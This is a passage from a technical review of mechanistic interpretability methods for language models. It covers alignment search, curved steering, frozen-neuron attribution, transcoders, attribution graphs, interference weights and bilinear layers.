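That loss comes from the shorter vector. Makelov and colleagues rescale the remainder to length one. In this network, rescaling restores the full effect, although a footnote in the reply says it would make the loss larger. But it also restores the full effect of $(1,1,0)$, because the output has a single dimension and the remainder always points the same way. The test therefore can't distinguish a good direction from a bad one, and Wu and colleagues are right that it fails on the toy example. An MLP layer with 768 output dimensions doesn't have this problem.

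Their other objection is that the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. Patching the MLP direction made the model choose the other name only 4.2% of the time, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. In Alpaca, a larger language model, their own searches reached about 85%. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure in the original paper, arguing that several components share the position signal and that three with an effect this size would be enough to change the answer. The directions for facts in GPT-2 XL did change the answer, so the objection doesn't apply to them.

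Makelov and colleagues had also anticipated the dispute over the word in their original paper. They concede that they have no definition of the true explanation, and that the MLP layer might contain two real signals that normally cancel. They consider this unlikely because signals that cancel almost exactly should be rare, whereas they predict such a direction in nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components. The conference version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), adds Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, as an author. It keeps the claim, though its abstract now directs it at "naïve approaches to subspace interventions".

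Much of the disagreement is about what the experiment should test. The patch shows that someone can influence the model's choice of name through this MLP layer, but it is poor evidence that GPT-2 normally makes the choice there. The random matrices are the best reason for thinking the evidence is poor, because a search that succeeds whatever the layer's weights are is little evidence of what the layer has learned.

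### Any network, any algorithm

If some features are not directions, it seems natural to let the alignment search use curved maps as well as rotations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) examines a search that allows any invertible function $\phi$. The researcher converts an activation $h$ to $\phi(h)$, replaces the chosen coordinates with those from another prompt, and converts back with $\phi^{-1}$. A map like this could isolate a feature that a network stores by magnitude, which no rotation can do.

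Sutter and colleagues prove that a perfect map always exists under five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The algorithm's steps can be matched to the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

Any algorithm for the task can then be aligned with any such network, as long as the swapped values come from real inputs. Roughly, this is because no two inputs share an activation, so the map itself can assign each activation the value that the algorithm's variable should have for that input. After a swap, the map can produce an activation that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues compare this to extreme overfitting.

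The theorem doesn't say that training would find such a map, so the researchers tried to train a reversible neural network as the map. The experiment used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, a version of the Mary and John task, and an algorithm whose one variable records the order of the names. The map reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy in randomly initialised models of every size. Those models can't do the task, so they don't meet the theorem's last condition. Among the trained models, only the two largest could do the task.

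In the 410-million-parameter model, the accuracy of rotations rose over training roughly in line with the model's own performance and came close to perfect only at the end, while an eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect throughout. In a small network that compares pairs of inputs, rotations found the algorithm's variables in the early layers and much less well in the third, while the non-linear map found them equally well in every layer. The more flexible map's results therefore didn't show where in the network the variables were, which the experiment was meant to determine.

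The dilemma in the title is that a rotation may miss a feature that the model stores in some other form, while a flexible map may find an algorithm that the model doesn't run. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose a level of complexity between the two. They are inclined to trust the rotations in the Pythia experiment, but say they can't justify this formally. The rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that even rotations can learn part of the task.

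### What could replace linearity?

A successful intervention is informative only if it could have failed. Rotations did worse on untrained Pythia models than on trained ones, so their success on a trained model is some evidence about what training produced. The eight-layer map succeeded on both, so its success provides no such evidence. Linear interventions are useful partly because they are restricted, whether or not every feature is linear. A researcher who drops the linear restriction needs another one under which the intervention can fail.

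One option is to require the map to work on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low, so this test would have ruled out the map that aligned so well with untrained models. But passing the test isn't sufficient, since the direction that Makelov and colleagues found in the MLP layer worked on new names and sentences.

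Another option is to penalise complexity. Researchers who train probes have had the same problem for years, since a powerful enough probe can learn a feature that the model doesn't use. They have tried measuring how much a probe can memorise, reporting accuracy alongside complexity, and preferring the probe with the shortest description. Sutter and colleagues say this debate was never settled and advise deciding case by case.

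The experiments with random weights suggest that researchers can run the same search on an untrained copy of the network as a baseline, and count only the trained network's improvement over it. This baseline requires no theory of how complex a map may be. It would have ruled out the eight-layer map, and a similar check with random MLP weights did expose the MLP direction as spurious.

Distributed alignment search adjusts its map until the model gives the desired answer, so that answer is not an independent test of the map. A researcher can instead fit the map to the model's natural activations, for example as a curve, and only then move an activation along it. Because the model's output was not used in the fitting, it can still contradict the account.

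### Steering along a curve

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on Llama 3.1 8B. They used questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the layer-28 activations for each correct answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then moved the activation from one answer to another in 50 steps, either in a straight line or along the curve.

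Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, probability shifted from each day to the next, while along the straight line it jumped between days that are not neighbours. Near the middle of the straight line, in this task and similar ones on months, letters and ages, the combined probability of all unrelated tokens was sometimes higher than that of any single answer. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve through the model's ordinary output probabilities and added up the steered outputs' distances from it along the path, using $-\log \sum_i \sqrt{p_i q_i}$ as the distance between distributions $p$ and $q$.

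They also ran the test in reverse, searching for activations that would make the outputs follow the second curve and checking how closely the resulting path matched the first. The $R^2$ columns show this match, with a straight line for comparison.

| Task | Output distance, straight line | Output distance, curve | $R^2$, straight line | $R^2$, reverse search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
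| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.24 | 0.47 |

Steering along the curve kept the outputs about 2.8 times closer to natural ones than steering along the straight line did. Part of this advantage is built in, because the curve passes through the average activation for every day on the way and the straight line doesn't. The reverse search is better evidence because it targeted only the outputs. However, Wurgaft and colleagues confined it to 32 dimensions of the space in which they had fitted the curve. Layer 28 is also close to the end of this 32-layer model, where activations and outputs should correspond closely in any case. A smooth path also doesn't show that the points between two days mean anything. In the same model, Gupta and colleagues found that moving a weekday halfway to the next along the ring hardly changed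 the predicted hour.

For behaviours with no obvious order, the results are mixed. Raval and colleagues transform activations with polynomials of degree two or three, take a straight step in the transformed space, and convert back, which gives a curved path in the original space. They compared this with ordinary steering on eight behaviours and traits in two small models. In the Llama model, the curved method raised the probability of the power-seeking answer by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for ordinary steering. In the Phi model, it raised corrigible answers by 93.4 points, compared with 2.1.

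But in Llama, the straight method did better on corrigibility (21 points against 17) and on three of the four traits. One of those was rudeness, where it raised the score by 85.7 points out of 100 and the curved method raised it by only 26.1. Overall, the curved method won 10 of the 16 comparisons, lost 5 and tied 1, so the abstract's claim that it "consistently outperforms" the straight method is too strong. The scores also measure only how much of the intended behaviour appeared, and a method can score well while pushing activations far from natural ones.

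Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, studied a case where side effects are easier to see. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched that distribution. With the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations for means from 300 to 700 lay on a curve. Moving the activations in a straight line from 300 towards 700 shifted the predicted mean to 500 but also made the predictions much more spread out. Moving them along the curve shifted the mean and kept the standard deviation close to 100.

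A linear readout still identified the mean at every layer, with 87% to 99% accuracy across nine possible values. But a probe trained to separate 300 from 350 worked only on nearby values. A feature can therefore be easy to read with linear probes even when no single vector changes it correctly.

Sarfati and colleagues then tested whether curves for different features can be added. They fitted one curve for the mean $\mu$, with the standard deviation fixed at 100, and another for the standard deviation $\sigma$, with the mean fixed at 500. If the two features contributed separately, the average activation for any combination would be

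$$c(\mu, \sigma) \approx c(500, 100) + u(\mu) + v(\sigma)$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the movements along the two curves. The predicted points did not match the real ones. Allowing each feature its own curve was not enough to make their contributions add up, so someone who wanted to steer both would have to fit the whole surface.

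## Can MLP layers be rewritten so that contributions add up again?

Researchers can rewrite MLP layers so that contributions add up, but every known method has a drawback. They can fix the non-linear parts at the values they take on one prompt, which gives an exact sum for that prompt alone. They can train a more readable network to replace the layer, which introduces errors. Or they can train a new model with a simpler non-linearity, which does not explain the models already in use.

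### Holding the gates open

Freezing a neuron's non-linearity means replacing it with multiplication by $g(z)/z$, the ratio of the neuron's activation to its input, fixed at its value on one prompt. This ratio acts as a gate, which for a ReLU is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. With all the gates frozen, the layer is an affine map, so its output is a sum of one term per input and a bias term.

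When both signals are present, all the neurons in the AND and OR networks are on. With the gates held open, the networks compute

$$\mathrm{AND}: \; u + v - 1 \qquad\qquad \mathrm{OR}: \; (u + v) - (u + v - 1) = 0\cdot u + 0\cdot v + 1$$

| Network | Share of $u$ | Share of $v$ | Bias | Sum | Frozen output without either signal | True output without either signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
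| OR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both sums are exact, but we can't tell from them what happens if an input is removed. In the OR network, the whole output is credited to the bias, even though the network outputs 0 when neither signal arrives.

The frozen formulas give the right answer when only one signal is missing, but this is a coincidence: the neuron with the threshold then receives an input of exactly 0, where an open gate and a closed one give the same result. The other version of the AND network, $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u+v-1.5)$, has the frozen form $2u + 2v - 3$ when both signals are present. This predicts −1 when $u$ is missing, but the true output is 0. The two versions agree on all four inputs, yet $u$ has a share of 1 in one and 2 in the other.

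Smooth activation functions work the same way. If two components each add 1 to the input of a GeLU neuron, the frozen factor is about 0.98, so each gets a share of about 0.98, and the shares add up to GeLU(2), or about 1.95. Removing one component would actually reduce the activation to 0.84, not to the 0.98 that the remaining share suggests. Attribution patching uses the slope instead, which is about 1.09 at an input of 2 and would give shares that add up to 2.17.

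### Circuits made of frozen neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, applied this idea to the whole of Llama 3.1 8B. They froze one factor in each kind of non-linear operation:

| Operation | Original | What they froze |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | $x_i / \sqrt{\epsilon + \overline{x^2}}$ | The divisor |
| Activation function (SiLU, a form of Swish) | $x_i \cdot \sigma(x_i)$ | The factor $\sigma(x_i)$ |
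| Attention | $\sum_k A_{qk} v_k$ | The attention weights $A_{qk}$ |

This does not make the model linear, because Llama's gated MLP layers still multiply two projections of the residual stream. The usual attribution, each input times its gradient, therefore adds up to twice the layer's true output. Arora and colleagues halve the gradient at every such product and prove that the attributions then add up correctly.

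The halving decides how to divide the interactions. Suppose components $u$ and $v$ add $g_u$ and $g_v$ to one side of a neuron's product and $p_u$ and $p_v$ to the other, and let $s$ be the frozen factor. The share of $u$ is then

$$s\left[\, g_u p_u + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(g_u p_v + g_v p_u\right) \right]$$

This is its own product plus half of its interaction with $v$, the same equal split as in the Shapley value. The contributions add up exactly to the total, but dividing the interaction equally is a convention.

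Arora and colleagues used the shares to look for small circuits for subject-verb agreement, where the model has to continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". They ranked the model's units, kept the highest-ranked ones, and set the rest to their average values. They tested the circuits on the original model, so errors in the frozen version could produce a bad ranking but could not inflate a circuit's measured performance.

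Earlier comparisons had treated each entry of an MLP layer's output vector as a "neuron", and by that definition neurons looked far worse than the features of sparse autoencoders. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations before $W_{\mathrm{out}}$, which made the circuits about a hundred times smaller. They suggest that this is because the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to align with neurons during training, whereas $W_{\mathrm{out}}$ mixes the neurons together.

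That comparison ranked the units by integrated gradients, and sparse autoencoders still had a small lead. Ranking by the frozen shares eliminated that lead. With this ranking, about 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb, and ablating them removed nearly all of it. The frozen method also needed one backward pass, while integrated gradients needed ten.

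They also traced how the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The method selected 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling the neurons' activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Scaling a single neuron in layer 23 made the model name the state instead of its capital on most of 50 similar questions.

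These results support using the frozen shares to find important neurons. They are weaker evidence about the sizes of the shares, which the circuit test does not check. A circuit of a few hundred neurons is too large for a person to read easily. The follow-up *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups the neurons and describes each group automatically.

### Following credit through attention

Fixing the attention weights leaves out the reason a head attends where it does. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, try to include it. They write attention heads and MLP layers in the same form,

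$$\sum_i \phi(S)_i\, U_i$$

In an attention head, $i$ indexes earlier positions, $\phi(S)_i$ is the attention weight, and $U_i$ is the vector the head moves from position $i$. In an MLP layer, $i$ indexes neurons, $\phi(S)_i$ is the activation, and $U_i$ is the neuron's output vector.

UNPACK fixes the weights $\phi(S)_i$ at their values on one prompt and passes credit for a logit backwards. It divides a component's credit among the entries $i$ according to what each one supplied, then divides each entry's credit among the earlier components that produced the score $S_i$. In an attention head, it sends a third of the credit back through each of the query, the key and the carried vector.

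This recovers a part of the Mary and John circuit that would be missed if attention patterns were held fixed. Across 100 prompts, the S-inhibition heads were typically the largest contributors to the name movers' queries, but ranked only about tenth for the keys. Wang and colleagues needed path patching to establish that connection. In five Pythia models, the method's connection strengths also predicted which components caused the most damage when hidden from later layers, with rank correlations within layers between 0.72 and 0.96.

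However, the credit depends on several choices besides the equal thirds. UNPACK ignores biases, so in the AND network it gives each input half the credit, whereas frozen gates give each input 1 and the bias −1. UNPACK also limits how large shares can grow when positive and negative terms nearly cancel. In the OR network, the two neurons contribute 2 and −1. Without the limit, UNPACK would divide each by their sum, 1, but the limit raises the divisor to 2.4, so only 0.42 of the credit reaches the inputs.

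High credit doesn't have to mean a large causal effect either. Chen and colleagues found that components in GPT-2's first layer received a lot of credit whether or not a prompt involved the task, much as a constant bias would. To distinguish these from the components that matter for the task, they had to run matched prompts without a repeated name. The method assigns credit from a single run, but interpreting the results may take a second prompt.

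### Replacing the layer with a transcoder

Freezing the neurons measures a connection on only one prompt. Suppose patching shows that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that we can't tell from this whether English surnames would activate it too, or whether Polish surnames always do.

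They address this with transcoders. A transcoder is a wide network with one hidden layer, trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input while keeping only a few hidden units active at a time:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\, x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Training minimises $\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active units and a worse fit. Each hidden unit is a feature with an encoder vector $e_i$, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector $d_i$, which it adds to the stream.

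If feature $i$ feeds a feature $j$ in a later layer at the same token, its contribution to the input of $j$ is

$$z_i \,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

apart from a normalisation factor. The activation $z_i$ changes from prompt to prompt, but the product $d_i \cdot e_j$ depends only on the weights. A feature can also reach $j$ from another token through an attention head, in which case the attention weight and the head's $W_{OV}$ matrix multiply its contribution as well. Once the attention weights and normalisation factors are fixed, the input to $j$ is a plain sum over earlier features, embeddings and constants.

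The contributions add up only as far as the input to $j$, because $j$ then applies its own ReLU. As in the AND network, an exact split of the input doesn't provide one for the activation. The transcoder moves the non-linearity from thousands of hard-to-interpret neurons to a few features that a person may be able to name.

Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as sparse and accurate as sparse autoencoders. When they tried to label 50 random features of each kind without knowing which was which, they found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features. Transcoders make connections easier to trace, and their features did not seem harder to interpret.

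### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the method at Anthropic with cross-layer transcoders. A feature in such a transcoder reads the stream at one layer and can write to the output of that MLP layer and every later one:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\!\left(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

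Here $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ approximates the output of MLP layer $\ell$. A JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise returns 0.

Ameisen and colleagues trained these transcoders for a small 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest transcoder for the small model had 10 million features, with about 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. A transcoder for Haiku with 30 million features had about 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

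When the transcoder replaced all the MLP layers of the small model, the model's top prediction matched the original's in about half of cases. The test used tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so easy tokens did not inflate the score. The match rate is still low for something meant to represent the model, partly because each layer's errors become input to the next.

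To study a single prompt, they therefore correct the errors. They freeze the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their original values, and at every layer and token they add an error term, the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's. The corrected model reproduces every activation and logit exactly. The contribution of a source $s$ to a target feature $t$, and the input to that feature, are then

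$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

where $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the linear paths between them. Drawing each contribution as an arrow gives an attribution graph.

Adding the error would make any approximation match exactly, so the match is not evidence that the transcoder is right. A better measure is how much of the influence on the output comes from the error terms. On one example prompt, the graph traced 61% of the influence back to the input tokens, and the rest came from unexplained error terms. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph traced 37% back to the input tokens.

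Cross-layer features also make the graphs shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version merged them into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the original model passes the signal along step by step, the graph describes a different mechanism.

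### What one threshold can compute

The linear input to each feature limits what the feature can detect, in a way that explains part of how models add. Suppose a feature were active for the sums 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 because both equal 5. Its input is a sum of a term for each number and a constant, so

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

If both terms on the left are above zero, at least one on the right must be too, so the feature would also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The AND and OR networks do not satisfy the same equation. No single feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers, so the model needs an intermediate step.

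Ameisen and colleagues found that step in Claude 3.5 Haiku. On the problem 36 + 59, one group of features responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and feeds into features for sums ending in 5. A parallel path estimates the rough size of the sum. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 and kept the tens digit from the other path. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, although adding 6 to 6 in the same way would give 92.

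### Do the graphs predict interventions?

Researchers can test an attribution graph's predictions about the original model. Ameisen and colleagues ablated each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how later features changed. The size of the change had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graph, so the graphs are a fairly good guide to which features affect which.

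Ameisen and colleagues also compared the whole corrected model with the original by making the same change in both. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 but a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The gap then grew with every layer, and the responses diverged more in size than in direction. They suspect that the frozen normalisation is the cause, since the original model rescales the residual stream after a change and the corrected model does not.

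Some of the agreement follows from how the test was set up. The researchers kept attention patterns fixed in the original model too. The decoder and encoder vectors then determine the direct link between two features, so that link is almost certain to pass the test. Only the indirect effects through other features are a real test. The researchers also often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values to change the model's output noticeably, which suggests that the features capture only part of the mechanism.

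A graph's explanation also depends on which output the graph traces. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, built graphs for Gemma 2 2B that traced either the next token's logit or the score of a linear probe for toxicity. Ablating features found only in the probe's graph lowered the average probe score from 103 to 41 and never changed the model's top token. Ablating features found only in the logit's graph changed the top token every time and barely moved the probe score. The separation was less clear for truthfulness, where ablating features found only in the probe's graph changed the top token in a quarter of cases.

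Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the graphs don't explain why attention heads attend where they do. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" came earlier. It doesn't show that an induction head attended to the earlier "Sally" because the word before it was "Aunt". A graph for the Mary and John prompt would have the same gap, because the S-inhibition heads work mainly by changing the name movers' attention.

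The graphs also show only active features, but a feature can matter because something has switched it off. In Haiku, for example, features for known people suppress features for being unable to answer. On unusual prompts, such as a request for malware written in scrambled capitals, nearly everything at the prompt's tokens is an error term.

### Large weights that do nothing

The products $d_i \cdot e_j$ are virtual weights between features, so it seems possible to learn from them how a model works in general. Interference makes this difficult because, with far more features than dimensions, almost every pair of features has some virtual weight between them, whether or not that weight is useful.

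In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) call such a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and no normalisation, and fitted a transcoder to its MLP layer. They then wrote out all of the roughly 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and logits.

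The model can complete "ACETYLCHOLINE", which requires predicting "E" after "IN". But on the direct path, the largest virtual weight from "IN" raises the logit for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse, though other paths normally outweigh it.

Turner and colleagues measured each weight's effectiveness, an estimate of how much it changes the output probabilities, and its helpfulness, which is how much the loss rises when they remove it. The size of a virtual weight was a poor guide to its helpfulness. Some large weights were useful, such as those from a feature for Chinese text to the tokens that begin Chinese characters, while others did nothing or did harm. Nearly all of the most effective weights were helpful.

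A real connection can be misleading if another path cancels its effect. For a feature that responds to line breaks, the largest positive direct weights came from positions in the text. The position signal arriving through attention almost exactly offset this direct input, so their sum was roughly constant and could not explain when the feature was active.

Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by about 0.01, which is a 1% rise in perplexity. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But that still leaves about 50 million of the 331 million weights, many more than the original model has parameters. In a random sample, 48% of the weights were helpful on average. Keeping 2.4% of them would preserve an estimated 90% of the total helpfulness, though this estimate ignores interactions between the removed weights.

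Turner and colleagues conclude that removing interference is necessary for reading a model's general circuits but not sufficient, and that a better choice of features may be needed. They could measure helpfulness only because the model was small. In the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues had found that many of the largest positive virtual weights connected features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens. This suggests that those weights are interference, but the connections might still matter in rare text.

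### Building the interactions in

The bilinear layers that Sharkey examined need neither frozen factors nor substitutes, because they have no activation function and their inputs interact only in pairs. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) trained models with such layers and read the interactions from the weights.

Let $P$ be the matrix that such a layer applies last. For any output direction $r$, such as a token's unembedding vector, the layer's output is

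$$r \cdot P\,(W_1 x \odot W_2 x) = x^{\top} Q\, x = \sum_i \lambda_i\, (q_i \cdot x)^2$$

The symmetric matrix $Q$ depends only on the weights, and its entries give the interaction between every pair of inputs. On inputs of 0 and 1, a bilinear layer can compute AND as $uv$ and OR as $u^2 + v^2 - uv$. The coefficients of $uv$, +1 and −1, are the interactions that otherwise take four runs to measure.

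The last expression splits $Q$ into its eigenvectors $q_i$, perpendicular directions whose contributions add up without interacting. For AND, this gives

$$uv = \tfrac{1}{4}(u+v)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(u-v)^2$$

The two terms add for every input, but each one squares a combination of $u$ and $v$. Contributions therefore add up over eigenvectors, but not over the components that wrote the signals.

Pearce and colleagues found that classifiers of handwritten digits kept almost the same accuracy with only a few eigenvectors per digit, many of which looked like strokes of the digit. They also trained a bilinear model on a puzzle from an interpretability contest, where an image's label depended on its similarity to a hidden target or to the target's negative, and found the target in one eigenvector from the model's weights.

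Researchers took sparse autoencoder features from a small language model and used an MLP layer's weights to work out how pairs of features combine. They found a circuit that reverses the predicted sentiment after the word "not". Because "not" has opposite effects after positive and negative text, no list of separate contributions could express this interaction.

These layers seem to perform only slightly worse than standard ones. Pearce and colleagues report that they reach the same loss as standard gated layers with equal training time, and a slightly higher loss with equal data. According to *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026), whole transformers can work this way if attention also replaces its softmax with a product of two linear attention patterns, and such transformers perform comparably to standard models on language tasks.

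Stacking bilinear layers brings back some of the difficulty. One layer combines inputs in pairs, two in a row can combine them in groups of four, and twelve can combine them in groups of up to 4,096. The whole model is still a polynomial, but it has too many coefficients to write out, so analysts have to work with one layer's factors at a time.

The larger obstacle is that companies don't deploy models with bilinear layers. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) notes that gated layers with an activation function remain the default, and that using a bilinear layer requires training a model from scratch. A layer with an activation function has no equivalent table of pairwise interactions.

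### Exactness, scope and fidelity

| Approach | Do the terms add up? | Scope | Fidelity to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen neurons | Exactly, if products are split in half | One prompt | Uses the model's own neurons and activations |
| UNPACK | Nearly, with a limit where terms cancel | One prompt | Uses the model's own components |
| Attribution graph with error terms | Exactly, up to each feature's threshold | One prompt | Same outputs on that prompt, but growing errors after a change |
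| Transcoder weights | Exactly for the transcoder's direct paths, up to each feature's threshold | All prompts | Approximate, with many weights that have no function |
| Bilinear layer | Exactly, as a sum over pairs | All inputs | Exact, but only for a model trained with such layers |

No approach gives an exact sum over single components for all inputs in an existing model, and better engineering could not produce one. The AND network cannot be written as $s(u) + t(v)$, so any description that is right for all four inputs must include an interaction between $u$ and $v$. With frozen neurons, the interaction is in gates that change from prompt to prompt. With transcoders, it is in the feature thresholds, and with bilinear layers, it is in explicit terms for pairs.

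Freezing neurons works well for finding the neurons behind one answer, because it takes little compute and doesn't require a substitute for the model. Transcoders are more useful when individual neurons are hard to interpret or when the question concerns many prompts, provided that the error terms are small and an intervention on the original model confirms the result. No one-prompt sum reliably predicts the effect of a large change to several components, and the direct way to find that effect is to make the change and run the model.
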